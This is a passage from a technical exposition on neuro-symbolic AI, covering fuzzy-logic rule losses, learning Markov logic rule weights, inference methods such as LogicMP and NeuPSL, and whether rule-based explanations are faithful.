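Andreoni and colleagues attribute the differences to the gradients. "Always" is a "for all" over time, so a network trained with Gödel logic learns from one observation per sequence, and one trained with Łukasiewicz logic often learns from none. With eight classes, the Gödel network classified 86 per cent of sequences correctly but misidentified four images in five, so its success at applying the rules was very poor evidence that it had learned the concepts in them.

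In both experiments, the network had to learn its concepts almost entirely through the rules. Derkinderen and colleagues point out that vanishing gradients matter less when the rules only add a term to an ordinary loss, because the labels still provide a signal.

Product logic doesn't perform best in every role. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a digit classifier with labels for only 1 per cent of its images, and added rules such as "two zeros are the same digit". Without rules, the classifier reached 95.2 per cent accuracy. When they took every operator from one logic, product reached 96.5 per cent, Gödel 95.3 and Łukasiewicz 94.9, although they gave the product rules ten times the weight of the others. On a second set of rules, about pairs of digits that sum to nine, they varied only the operators for "and" and "or". Łukasiewicz reached 97.0 per cent, while product and Gödel fell to about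 20.

Their explanation is that "and" joins only a few atoms, so the Łukasiewicz gradient rarely vanishes there, whereas "for all" joins many groundings. They found that the choice of operator for "for all" mattered most. Their best systems mixed operators from different logics, which makes the rules harder to interpret because two formulas that mean the same in ordinary logic can have different truth degrees. Rewording a rule without changing its ordinary meaning can therefore change what the network learns.

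Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained digit classifiers on the rule that small changes to an image's pixels must not change the answer. They then tested the networks with a gradient-based attack, which searched for an altered image that broke the rule, and with a stricter check, a verification program that tried to prove no such image existed. For networks trained with the three fuzzy logics, the attack failed on 92 to 95 per cent of test images, but the program could not prove the rule for any image it examined.

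Flinkow and colleagues note that fuzzy gradients vanish once a rule is satisfied, which makes nearby violations hard to find. Their logic uses smooth versions of the minimum and maximum and lets truth values be any number, so a satisfied rule still has a gradient. After training with this logic, the program proved the rule for 46 per cent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs. They describe the experiments as purely demonstrative.

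### Where the rule weight enters

In the simplest arrangement, each rule's loss is multiplied by its weight and added to the ordinary loss from the labels:

total loss = label loss + Σ weight × rule loss

For the fuzzy logics, the rule loss is usually 1 minus the truth degree. With a weight of 1.5, image 7 adds the following amounts:

| Score | Rule loss | Loss with weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz or hinge loss | 0 | 0 |
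| Product | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Semantic loss | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The same weight therefore has a different effect in each logic. With the hinge loss, even a weight of 1,000 would leave this rule-breaking prediction unpenalised. The effect also depends on the formula for "for all". If the loss sums the groundings, each counts with the full weight of 1.5, but if it averages 1,000 of them, each counts with only 0.0015.

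The product formula is closest to the Markov logic network. If the atoms are independent, this grounding contributes on average 1.5 times the product truth degree to the sum in the exponent. Probabilistic soft logic also puts its weights in an exponent, as exp(−Σ weight × hinge loss), but it assigns probabilities to combinations of truth degrees. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) uses this to distinguish NeuPSL, the neural version of probabilistic soft logic, from Logic Tensor Networks, which compute a single truth degree from a single set of scores.

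Semantic loss treats every rule as hard, so its weight applies to the whole set. To weight the tiger rule and the collar rule separately, a developer has to compute a loss for each, 0.36 and 0.45. With both weights set to 1, these add up to 0.81, which is less than the loss of 1.09 for both rules together because the separate losses leave out part of the conflict between the rules.

Developers often set these weights by trial and error. Flinkow and colleagues instead use one weight for the whole logical loss and adjust it so that the gradients from the labels and the rules have similar sizes. Letting gradient descent choose the weights in the formula above would fail. Rule losses are never negative, so training could always reduce the total by shrinking every weight to zero, which would switch the rules off.

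## Learning the rule weights together with the network

A Markov logic network avoids this collapse because its probabilities must add up to one. Raising a rule's weight raises the score of every world that satisfies the rule, but it also raises the partition function Z, which divides all the scores. For a fully labelled example, the gradient of the log probability with respect to a weight is:

gradient = true groundings in the data − average number of true groundings under the model

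With a weight of 1.5, the fifteen worlds that satisfy the tiger rule have a total probability of 0.985. A training photograph that satisfies the rule therefore gives a gradient of 1 − 0.985, or 0.015, which raises the weight slightly, while one that breaks the rule gives a gradient of −0.985, which lowers the weight sharply. The weight settles when the model's probability of satisfying the rule equals the fraction of training photographs that satisfy it.

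### Two obstacles

The average under the model depends on Z. For one image with four atoms, Z has sixteen terms, one for each possible world. The page with 512 pieces of text has 262,144 atoms, so Z has 2^262,144 terms, a number with about 79,000 digits. Some rules have enough structure to shorten the sum, but Xu and colleagues point out that exact counting for the transitivity rule is #P-complete, so no efficient method is known.

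A method that avoids computing Z still has to handle the groundings at every training step. The page has 134 million of them. Cora, a dataset for finding duplicate citations, has more than 300 billion groundings and only about 10,000 known facts.

### Variational expectation-maximisation

Three systems avoid both obstacles with the same two-step procedure. *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning* (Qu and Tang, 2019) used it for pLogicNet, and *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used it for ExpressGNN. Both fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Newton was born in the UK". Yu and colleagues applied the procedure to images in NSF-SRL, their system with the leopard, zebra and tiger rules.

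The training data give the values of some ground atoms, the observed ones, and leave the others hidden. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the observed atoms, but this means summing over every combination of values for the hidden ones. Variational training instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed the log of that probability, the evidence lower bound:

log P(observed) ≥ E_Q[log P(observed, hidden)] − E_Q[log Q(hidden)]

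Q is a simpler distribution over the hidden atoms, and E_Q is the average under Q. The two sides are equal if Q matches the true distribution of the hidden atoms given the observed ones. Otherwise, the gap measures how far Q is from that distribution.

All three systems use a mean-field approximation, in which Q treats the hidden atoms as independent and so consists of one probability for each atom. The bound then becomes:

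Σ weight × Σ E_Q[truth of each grounding] − log Z − Σ E_Q[log Q(atom)]

If all four atoms of image 7 are hidden and Q gives them the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the tiger rule again holds with probability 0.70 and adds 1.5 × 0.70 to the bound. The last term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of Q, which is largest when every probability is 0.5. It therefore keeps the scores from becoming more extreme than the rules and data justify. The formulas here are the standard ones, whereas Yu and colleagues omit the logarithm from this term and the exponential and the weights from Z.

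A neural network computes Q, so the system doesn't have to store a separate probability for every atom. pLogicNet uses a model that represents each entity and relation by a list of numbers, and ExpressGNN uses a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between entities. In NSF-SRL, the perception network has two parts, a task network that predicts labels and a concept network that computes Q. Training repeats these steps:

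1. The task network predicts a provisional label for an image and outputs a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the image.
2. The system selects the rules most closely related to the image, such as those that mention its label, and grounds only these.
3. The concept network turns the feature vector of one object into a probability for each property, and those of two objects into a probability for each relation.
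4. In the expectation step, or E-step, the rule weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts both networks. The objective combines the task network's score on the labels, the score from the rules, and a term that keeps the concept network close to the provisional labels.
5. In the maximisation step, or M-step, the networks stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rule weights.

Z depends only on the rule weights, so the E-step can ignore it. The developer chooses a coefficient for each of the three parts of the E-step objective. The coefficient for the rules scales every rule's effect on the networks, so the learned rule weights alone do not show how strongly the rules shaped the networks.

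### Updating a weight

The M-step does change Z, so it replaces the likelihood with the pseudo-likelihood, which Besag proposed in 1975. This score predicts each atom from the atoms that share a grounding with it, known as its Markov blanket:

Σ log P(atom | its Markov blanket)

Each prediction compares only two possibilities, that the atom is true and that it is false, and Z cancels out.

Suppose an image labeled "tiger" meets the rule's three conditions and the rule's weight is 1.5. The rule predicts "tiger" with probability 0.82, so the gradient is 1 − 0.82, or 0.18. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.518. For a ginger tabby that meets the same conditions, the gradient is 0 − 0.82, or −0.82, so one tabby lowers the weight by more than four tigers raise it. In the invented collection of 192 tigers and 8 tabbies, the gradients at the starting weight add up to about 28.5, so the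 weight rises. It stops at 3.18, where the rule predicts "tiger" with probability 0.96, the share of tigers among the 200 animals.

All three papers print this gradient as the atom's value minus its predicted probability. That is correct for a rule's conclusion when the conditions hold. If a condition is false, the rule holds whether or not the conclusion is true, so the gradient is zero. For an atom in the conditions, the correct gradient has the opposite sign. For example, when an animal is tawny, striped and not a tiger, the rule predicts that it isn't catlike, so the weight decreases if the animal is catlike.

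For a hidden atom, the network's probability replaces the label. If the concept network gives "tiger" a probability of 0.59 and the rule gives it 0.82, the gradient is 0.59 − 0.82, or −0.23. If the E-step has already moved the network's probability to 0.82, the gradient is zero. A hidden atom can therefore change the rule weights only where the network's probability differs from the one the rules give.

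This arrangement can reinforce its own mistakes. In its E-step, pLogicNet uses the rules to compute a probability for each hidden fact, and treats the fact as a positive training example if the probability exceeds a threshold. If a fact with probability 0.82 passes, the network learns to score it close to 1, and the next M-step raises the rule's weight, although nobody has observed the fact. Qu and Tang's results suggest that this effect stayed limited. On FB15k, a knowledge graph with about 15,000 entities, the rules found 64,929 facts in the first round and 76,268 in the third, while the share that were correct stayed at 79 per cent, which means about one in five of these training examples was wrong.

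The choice of groundings can also bias a weight. If NSF-SRL grounds only the rules that mention an image's label, it never applies the tiger rule to a ginger tabby, which is labeled "cat". Every tiger image then raises the rule's weight and nothing lowers it, so the weight keeps growing until training stops.

### Approximate and exact weights

Even with every atom observed and every grounding included, the pseudo-likelihood can give a different weight from the exact likelihood. The tiger rule is small enough to compute both. Suppose that the 10,000 invented photographs include the 192 tigers, the 8 tabbies, and 200 other animals that have exactly two of the three properties and are not tigers:

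| What training maximises | Learned weight | Probability of tiger when all three conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood of all atoms | 4.42 | 0.99 |
| Pseudo-likelihood of all atoms | 2.51 | 0.92 |
| Likelihood of "tiger" given the three conditions | 3.18 | 0.96 |

Only the last weight reproduces the true share of 0.96. The exact likelihood gives a higher weight because, in a model with only this rule, nothing else can account for how few photographs show a tawny, striped, catlike animal that isn't a tiger. The pseudo-likelihood counts each tabby four times, because changing any one of its four atoms would satisfy the rule. Adding rules about how common each property is would change these numbers.

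Discriminative training fits only the atoms that the system will have to predict. Singla and Domingos proposed it for Markov logic networks in 2005, and Zhang and colleagues list that work among efforts to make these networks more accurate. At realistic scale, comparisons with exact weights are hard because nobody can compute the exact weights.

Researchers instead test whether learned weights improve predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested ExpressGNN on FB15k-237, a harder version of the same knowledge graph, both with all weights fixed at 1 and with learned weights. Learning the weights raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, from 0.45 to 0.49 with the full training data, but only from 0.181 to 0.185 for relations that had no training examples. These gains do not show that the weights are well calibrated, since a ranking can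 improve while the probabilities behind it are wrong.

### One mean-field step

Xu and colleagues compute Q in a different way in LogicMP. They start from the perception network's scores and apply an update formula, without training another network for the purpose:

new log odds = network's log odds + Σ weight × (support for true − support for false)

The sum is over the groundings that contain the atom. A grounding's support for a value of the atom is the probability that the other atoms have values that would break the rule if the atom had the opposite value.

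For "tiger" in image 7, this is the probability that the animal is catlike, tawny and striped, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.504. The log odds of "tiger" rise from −0.41 to −0.41 + 1.5 × 0.504, or 0.35, and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.59. For "catlike", the rule supports "false" if the animal is tawny, striped and not a tiger, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.336. The log odds of "catlike" fall from 2.20 to 1.69, and its probability from 0.90 to 0.84.

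LogicMP updates all the atoms at once and repeats the step with the new probabilities. For a single rule, the result can be compared with the exact answer:

| | Catlike | Tawny | Striped | Tiger | Probability that the rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After one step | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| After many steps | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
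| Exact | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The final probabilities of the individual atoms are all within about 0.02 of the exact ones, but the probability of breaking the rule is twice the exact value because the approximation loses the dependence between the atoms. In the exact distribution, an animal that meets all three conditions is a tiger with probability 0.75, whereas the mean-field distribution gives "tiger" a probability of 0.54 whether or not the conditions hold.

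### LogicMP's tensor form

An ordinary mean-field program works through the groundings one by one and, for each, considers every combination of values the other atoms can take. Xu and colleagues prove that only one combination matters. For "tiger", it is the one in which all three conditions are true, since the other seven satisfy the rule whatever value "tiger" takes. The work for each grounding therefore no longer grows exponentially with the length of the rule.

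They also process all the groundings of a rule together. In the transitivity rule, the support for a and c being in the same block is:

Σ over b of Q(a and b share a block) × Q(b and c share a block)

This is the formula for multiplying two matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly. The rule has three atoms, so one step needs three such operations on tensors (arrays of numbers). LogicMP completes inference over all 134 million groundings for a page in 0.03 seconds.

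A good order of operations reduces the computation for longer rules. A rule that links a to d through b and c has 512⁴ groundings, or about 69 billion. Combining the first two links and then combining the result with the third takes about 268 million multiplications.

Because of the sum over b, the same weight also has a stronger effect in a larger block. If the weight is 0.5 and each link has probability 0.9, one intermediate piece of text adds about 0.4 to the log odds that a and c belong together. Eighteen add about 7.3, which makes the conclusion nearly certain. A weight learned on pages with short blocks may therefore be far too strong for pages with long ones.

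Xu and colleagues tested LogicMP on FUNSD, a collection of scanned forms whose text the network must group into blocks. The transitivity rule raised the average F1 score over eight runs from 82.0 to 83.3. For blocks with more than 20 pieces of text, the score rose from 46.7 to 50.1. Penalizing each broken grounding during training, without a rule layer at prediction time, left the overall score at 82.0 and raised the score for these long blocks to 47.8. The researchers explain that the network's predictions about distant pieces of text are often uncertain, and the rule lets its other predictions correct them.

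The pattern was similar when they labelled names in news text. One of their rules was that names in the same list tend to be of the same type, such as football clubs. On texts with lists, LogicMP raised the F1 score from 94.7 to 97.4.

Comparing LogicMP with ExpressGNN also provides evidence about the effect of leaving groundings out of training. ExpressGNN originally trained on about 16,000 sampled groundings, while LogicMP was fast enough to use 20 million. On the university department database from the original Markov logic experiments, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.11 to 0.30. On Cora it rose from 0.64 to 0.82. Both systems fixed all rule weights at 1, so better weights can't explain the improvement.

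### Convex inference in NeuPSL

Probabilistic soft logic avoids sums over possible worlds because its atoms take truth degrees. *NeuPSL* (Pryor, Dickens and colleagues, 2023) describes its neural version, which predicts by finding the truth degrees that minimize the energy, the weighted sum of the hinge losses. If no weight is negative, the energy is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the lowest.

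This makes inference fast. Citeseer is a network of scientific papers linked by citations, and the task was to predict each paper's topic. One of the rules was that linked papers tend to share a topic. The neural network alone classified 57.8 per cent of papers correctly, and the rules alone 50.9 per cent. Together they reached 67.3 per cent, and inference took 4 seconds. DeepStochLog, a system that calculates probabilities from logic programs, reached 61.3 per cent in 34 seconds.

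Hinge-loss inference can still run out of memory. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it scored perfectly on four sets of family relationships but could not handle the fifth and largest, where ExpressGNN scored 0.99.

The weights in this system also lose their probabilistic meaning. The system predicts a single best set of truth degrees. Unless the energy includes a regularisation term, multiplying every weight by ten does not change this prediction, because only the ratios between the weights matter. As in training, the hinge loss does not penalise the broken rule in image 7.

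NeuPSL uses bilevel learning, in which one optimisation runs inside another. The inner optimisation finds the best truth degrees for the hidden atoms, given the current weights and network scores. The outer optimisation adjusts the weights and the network to give correct answers a low energy. Comparing the system's full prediction with the labels would require solving for every atom at each step. Pryor and colleagues avoid this by minimising the energy of the labelled examples directly, so the inner optimisation covers only the hidden atoms.

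This loss brings back the collapse of the weights to zero, so the system needs a separate safeguard against it.

### Compiled circuits and their bounds

When a problem is small enough, a program can avoid approximation by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. It takes one atom at a time and branches on whether that atom is true. For image 7, the tiger rule is satisfied in four branches:

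- "catlike" is false: 0.1
- "catlike" is true and "tawny" false: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- "catlike" and "tawny" are true and "striped" false: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216
- all three conditions and "tiger" are true: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.202

The probabilities of the branches that satisfy the rule add up to 0.70, the exact probability that the rule holds, without the program listing all fifteen worlds. To include the weight, the program multiplies this total by e^1.5 and adds the probability of the branch that breaks the rule, which gives the exact Z. A backward pass through the circuit gives the gradients. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (2022) explains that the forward and backward passes each take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

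The compiled circuit can be enormous. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) notes that compilation is efficient for some types of constraint and theoretically hard for others. The order of the atoms also affects the circuit's size. According to *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023), the worst order can produce an exponentially larger circuit than the best, and finding the best is hard, although heuristics do well in practice. When Xu and colleagues tried to compile the transitivity rule, the program failed if there were more than eight pieces of text.

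A program can stop early and use only the branches it has found, which gives a lower bound on the probability. The bound may be close while its gradient points the wrong way. If the circuit for the tiger rule contains only the last of the four branches, raising the score for "catlike" raises the bound, even though it lowers the probability that the rule holds in the full circuit. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen describe this problem in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) and add a second circuit, built from the violations found so far, which gives an upper bound. Using both circuits limits the error in the gradient with almost no extra computation. They tested the method on Bayesian networks, a simpler kind of probabilistic model, but not yet in a complete system with a neural network. The bounds can also be loose when the program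 has explored little of the problem.

### Sampling possible worlds

The exact gradient of a weight compares the data with an average under the model, which a program can estimate from a sample of worlds. Gibbs sampling draws this sample by repeatedly choosing an atom and redrawing its value given the others. This works poorly when rules are nearly hard. To move a piece of text from one large block to another, the sampler has to change dozens of atoms one by one, and nearly every intermediate world breaks the transitivity rule. The sampler can therefore stay near one arrangement for a very long time, and the estimated average then reflects only the worlds it has visited.

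In *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks*, Jung, Marra and Kuželka (2026) address this by running many samplers at five noise levels. They train a separate model for each level on data with some atoms randomly changed. At high noise, the constraints are weaker and the samplers move freely. Samplers at neighbouring levels regularly propose to swap worlds, which lets the low-noise samplers reach worlds they would rarely find alone.

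The researchers tested this method on generating molecules, with 100 samplers at each level. It recovered more test-set molecules than 500 ordinary Gibbs samplers did with the same neural model. Adding ordinary samplers without swaps seemed to make results worse.

If run long enough, the method samples exactly from its target distribution, so it preserves the dependence between atoms that a mean-field approximation loses. In practice, training takes only a few sampling steps between updates, and the lowest noise level in the experiments was slightly above zero. These models also have no written rules. A neural network scores each world as a whole, so the trained weights are not attached to statements a person can read.

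### Choosing which groundings to keep

All these methods need less computation with fewer groundings. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (Castellano Ontiveros, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of groundings with two numbers. The width is how many of a grounding's conditions may be missing from the known facts, and the depth is how many reasoning steps the system may use to establish them.

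Suppose a system has to determine whether Spain is in Europe, using the rule that neighbouring countries are in the same region. Its facts are that France borders Spain, Italy borders France, and Italy is in Europe. With width 0 and depth 1, it rejects the grounding about France and Spain because France's region is not among these facts. With width 1 and depth 2, it can first use Italy's region to infer that France is in Europe, and then infer the same for Spain.

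In the researchers' tests on such geographical questions, only a depth of 3 gave good results on questions that needed three steps. On larger graphs, increasing width and depth helped less and made training much slower. On WN18RR, a graph of about 41,000 word meanings, going from width 0 and depth 1 to width 1 and depth 2 raised one system's mean reciprocal rank from 0.442 to 0.456 and increased its training time from about 7 hours to 21. On a graph of family relationships, the same change lowered another system's score from 0.940 to 0.918 and multiplied its training time by five. Using every grounding was infeasible on both graphs, even though the family graph has only 104 people.

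The lower score seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved with more groundings. The system whose score fell probably overfit, a risk that Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues warn about, because it learns how to combine the atoms in each grounding. Xu and colleagues' system, LogicMP, applied fixed rules with fixed weights, so it was less able to fit accidental patterns in the extra groundings.

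When training fits a rule's weight only to the rule's conclusions, it can leave out groundings whose conditions are known to be false without harming the weight, because their gradient is zero. Leaving out groundings whose conditions are unknown can bias the weight, because those that remain come from the best-documented part of the graph, where the rule may hold more or less often than elsewhere. Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues classify ExpressGNN among the systems that keep only groundings with known conditions.

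## Reading an explanation off the trained model

After training, a system has a perception network and a list of weighted rules, most of which have nothing to do with any given image. To explain a label, it must choose which rule to show. NSF-SRL, the system of Yu and colleagues, does this in four steps when the class was present in training:

1. The task network predicts a label and outputs a feature vector.
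2. The system looks for rules that contain the predicted label.
3. The concept network uses the feature vector to give each atom in these rules a probability.
4. The system multiplies the probabilities of each rule's atoms and shows the rule with the highest product.

If the atoms are independent, the product is the probability that they are all true. The product, unlike the rule's truth degree, is appropriately low when the conditions are absent, since the rule then explains nothing. The formula leaves out the rule's learned weight, so a rule with weight 0.1 can score higher than one with weight 5.

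In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the system detects that a laptop is next to a keyboard or mouse. The highest-scoring rule is the one built from annotations:

laptop(x) ∧ next to(x, y) ⇒ keyboard(y) ∨ mouse(y)

They present this rule as the reason the system detected "next to", but "next to" is one of the rule's conditions. If the second object is a keyboard or a mouse, the rule holds wherever the object is. If it is anything else, such as a coffee cup, the rule holds only when the object is not next to the laptop. In a Markov logic network, this rule can therefore only lower the probability of "next to" or leave it unchanged.

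The "or" causes another problem. Suppose "laptop", "next to" and "keyboard" each have probability 0.9 and "mouse" has 0.05. Multiplying all four gives 0.04, so the rule scores badly because the network assigns a high probability to only one of the two objects. Treating "keyboard or mouse" as a single item with probability 0.95 would give 0.77.

Yu and colleagues describe their approach as a new way to quantify interpretability. The score measures how confident the concept network is in a rule's atoms. Their evidence that it tracks interpretability is two examples, the laptop and a black-billed cuckoo whose bill, wing and tail are highlighted in a heatmap.

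### Why short rules win

Each extra atom multiplies the score by at most 1. Three atoms with probability 0.9 give a score of 0.73, and eight give 0.43. A rule with three atoms at 0.76 would score slightly higher than the one with eight at 0.9. Yu and colleagues also mention evaluating rules with Łukasiewicz logic, which penalises length even more. Under it, three atoms at 0.9 score 0.70, and eight score 0.20.

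Removing a condition can therefore never lower a rule's score. In image 7, the probabilities of "catlike", "tawny" and "striped" multiply to 0.50. Without "tawny", the product is 0.63, and "striped" alone gives 0.70. If the list contained all three versions of the tiger rule, the system would show "anything striped is a tiger", the version with the most exceptions.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities removes the penalty for longer rules, but it can hide a failed condition. A rule with seven atoms at 0.95 and one at 0.10 has a geometric mean of 0.72, so it ranks above a rule with three atoms at 0.70. Showing each atom's probability beside the rule is safer, because readers can then see which condition is in doubt.

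### Whether the rule produced the label

For a class seen in training, NSF-SRL picks the label before it searches the rules, so the search can only return a rule for that label. If the network misclassifies a ginger tabby as a tiger, the system searches for the best tiger rule and will probably find one that fits well, since the tabby is catlike, tawny and striped.

For an unseen class, a rule determines the label from the concept scores. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes explanations of this type as faithful to the explicit symbolic computation, but adds that they don't explain how the network produced its symbols. The rule can correctly show that "striped" led to "tiger" without showing why the network predicted "striped".

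Computing the label from concepts also lets users correct mistakes. If the system misses a tiger because it scored "striped" at 0.2, a user can change that score to 1 and the system will recompute the label. The same correction does nothing in NSF-SRL when the class was present in training.

*Π-NeSy* (2025) uses this design to explain an answer with more than a single matching rule. Its rules compute a degree of possibility for each answer, and the system can identify which input changes would leave that degree the same. For tigers, such an explanation might be "even if the animal were less tawny, the answer would still be tiger". When the answer is wrong, the system can also find the conditions the inputs would have to meet to give the right one.

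Some designs mix the two arrangements. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) describes a classifier for restaurant reviews with concepts such as "food" and "service". One branch combines these concepts into rules, but the final label comes from a separate branch that uses both the concepts and the language model's features of the text. Both branches learn from the same training labels, so they will often agree. Yang expects the rule branch to perform badly as a classifier because it ignores the text features, so its rules can't fully account for the final labels.

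### What a weight leaves out

A system that shows a rule might also show its weight. It is tempting to read the weight as the probability that the rule is true, but Thimm (2014), in *Coherence and Compatibility of Markov Logic Networks*, gives a formula that shows how far apart the two can be. For a rule with no variables left and no other rules around it:

weight = ln( p/(1 − p) × worlds that break the rule / worlds that satisfy it )

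Here p is the probability that the rule holds. If an expert believes the tiger rule is true of 90 per cent of animals, the weight is ln(9 × 1/15), or −0.51, because one world breaks the rule and fifteen satisfy it. The weight is negative because assigning each property by coin toss would satisfy the rule about 94 per cent of the time, which is more than the expert's 90 per cent. If the expert instead means that 90 per cent of catlike, tawny, striped animals are tigers, the weight needs to be 2.20.

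Even this conversion fails when there are several rules. In one of Thimm's examples, a statement and its negation both have weight 10. Either weight alone would make its statement nearly certain, but together they give a probability of 0.5, the same as having no rules. Thimm proposes a coherence score that compares each rule's actual probability with the one its weight would give it alone. In one version, the contradictory pair scores 0.5 and an empty set of rules scores 1, so a developer can tell whether a probability of 0.5 comes from conflicting rules or from having none.

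Ranking rules by weight is also a poor way to explain a particular prediction, because the ranking is the same for every image. Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Explanations using Markov Logic*, illustrate this with three overlapping rules of weights 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The rule with weight 0.7 had less influence on the answer than the one with 0.6, and adding it changed the influence of the other two. They instead score a rule by its contribution to the log odds of the answer:

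contribution = weight × (true groundings if the answer is true − true groundings if it is false)

When some atoms are unknown, each rule's contribution is averaged over sampled worlds. Suppose the animal in image 7 is certainly catlike, tawny, striped and collared. The tiger rule, with weight 1.5, contributes +1.5 to "tiger", and the collar rule, with weight 2, contributes −2. If the animal has no collar, the collar rule contributes nothing, although ranking the rules by weight would still put it first.

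LogicMP, the layer that revises the network's scores, allows a similar breakdown. In its first step on image 7, the network supplies log odds of −0.41 for "tiger" and the rule adds 0.76. A user can see that the label would have been different without the rule.

### Two copies of one rule

Suppose that a list contains the tiger rule and also "nothing catlike, tawny and striped fails to be a tiger", which means the same thing. In the invented collection with 192 tigers and 8 tabbies, a single copy trained to predict "tiger" from the three conditions learned a weight of 3.18. With two copies, the data determine only the sum of the weights. Both copies have the same gradient, so training moves them by the same amount and preserves any difference in their starting values:

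| Starting weights | Learned weights | Probability of tiger with both copies | With only the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.59 and 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 3 and 0 | 3.09 and 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.09 and 3.09 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

All three systems make identical predictions, but a reader who sees only the first copy of the rule would judge it moderately strong, strong or almost irrelevant, depending on the system. A third rule with weight 2 would outrank both copies in the first system but only one of them in the others. A penalty on large weights would give each copy a weight of 1.59, which makes the weights reproducible but still understates the rule's importance. Rules that overlap without being identical cause a milder version of this problem that is harder to spot.

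### Weights and the number of objects

The tiger rule applies to one animal at a time, so its weight has the same effect in a collection of ten photographs as in one of ten thousand. Rules about relations can behave very differently. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, discuss rules of the form P(x, y) ⇒ Q(x), such as "if camera y has photographed animal x, then x lives in the reserve". Suppose this is the only rule, and nobody yet knows which cameras have photographed the animal. The probability that it lives in the reserve is then:

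| Rule weight | 1 camera | 10 cameras | 100 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.90 | over 0.999 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

Installing more cameras pushes the model's probability that the animal is a resident close to 1, even before anyone has looked at a photograph. A resident satisfies the rule whether or not a given camera has photographed it, but any photograph of a non-resident would break the rule. Each extra camera therefore shifts probability towards the worlds in which the animal is a resident. With 100 cameras, the smallest and largest weights in the table give almost the same probability. Koponen (2025) says in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* that learned parameters of this kind "lose their meaning" on large enough collections.

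Koponen also proves that raising a rule's weight and enlarging the collection of objects can have opposite effects. One of the rules in the proof is that no object is connected to two others. Raising the weight in a collection of fixed size makes the rule nearly certain to hold everywhere, but enlarging the collection at any fixed weight makes it nearly certain to fail somewhere.

Domingos and Lowd argue that Markov logic is quite robust in practice, because the number of relations per object tends to change far less than the number of objects, and irrelevant objects cancel out once the evidence is known. The camera rule supports the second point. If the records show which cameras photographed the animal, the other cameras have no effect, so two photographs add twice the rule's weight to the log odds however many cameras there are.

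Mittal and colleagues trained networks on artificial groups of 20 to 100 people, then predicted who smoked in groups of up to 1,000, with every friendship known. Accuracy dropped drastically in the larger groups. Their method for generating friendships also gave people more friends in larger groups, about 17 each in a group of 100 and about 122 each in a group of 1,000.

Dividing each weight by the number of groundings that can affect an atom reduces the problem, but not for every rule. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) gives two simple examples in which the probabilities on large collections don't depend on the weights, with or without scaling. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, prove that for rules about one property and one relation, arbitrarily small changes to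 the weights can determine whether the probability of a statement converges as the collection grows. Dividing the weights by the number of objects makes every such probability converge to 0 or 1, but then the limits don't depend on the weights.

A learned weight is easier to interpret if the system also reports the size of the training collection and the typical number of relations per object.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

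An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A developer can test this by changing one part of the system and checking whether the label responds as the explanation implies. For some systems, the design already determines part of the result:

| System | Change one concept score | Delete the displayed rule |
|---|---|---|
| NSF-SRL, class seen in training | Label stays the same | Label stays the same |
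| NSF-SRL, unseen class | Label can change | Label can change |
| LogicMP | Label can change | Label can change |
| CLMN | Label can change | Label stays the same |

In LogicMP's first step on image 7, either setting "striped" to 0 or deleting the rule lowers "tiger" from 0.59 to 0.40. Without the rule, the prediction at this step would therefore be "not a tiger".

Deleting a rule to see whether it matters can give the wrong answer when rules overlap. If the model has two copies of a rule, each with weight 1.59, deleting either one lowers the probability of "tiger" from 0.96 to 0.83. The model still predicts "tiger", so each copy looks unnecessary, but deleting both lowers the probability to 0.5. Developers should therefore test deleting groups of related rules as well as single ones.

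A developer has to retrain NSF-SRL without a rule to find out whether that rule influenced its label for a familiar class. Yu and colleagues removed the whole symbolic module from training, which reduced accuracy on digit addition and on unseen classes. This is good evidence that the module helps training, but it doesn't show whether a particular rule influenced a particular label.

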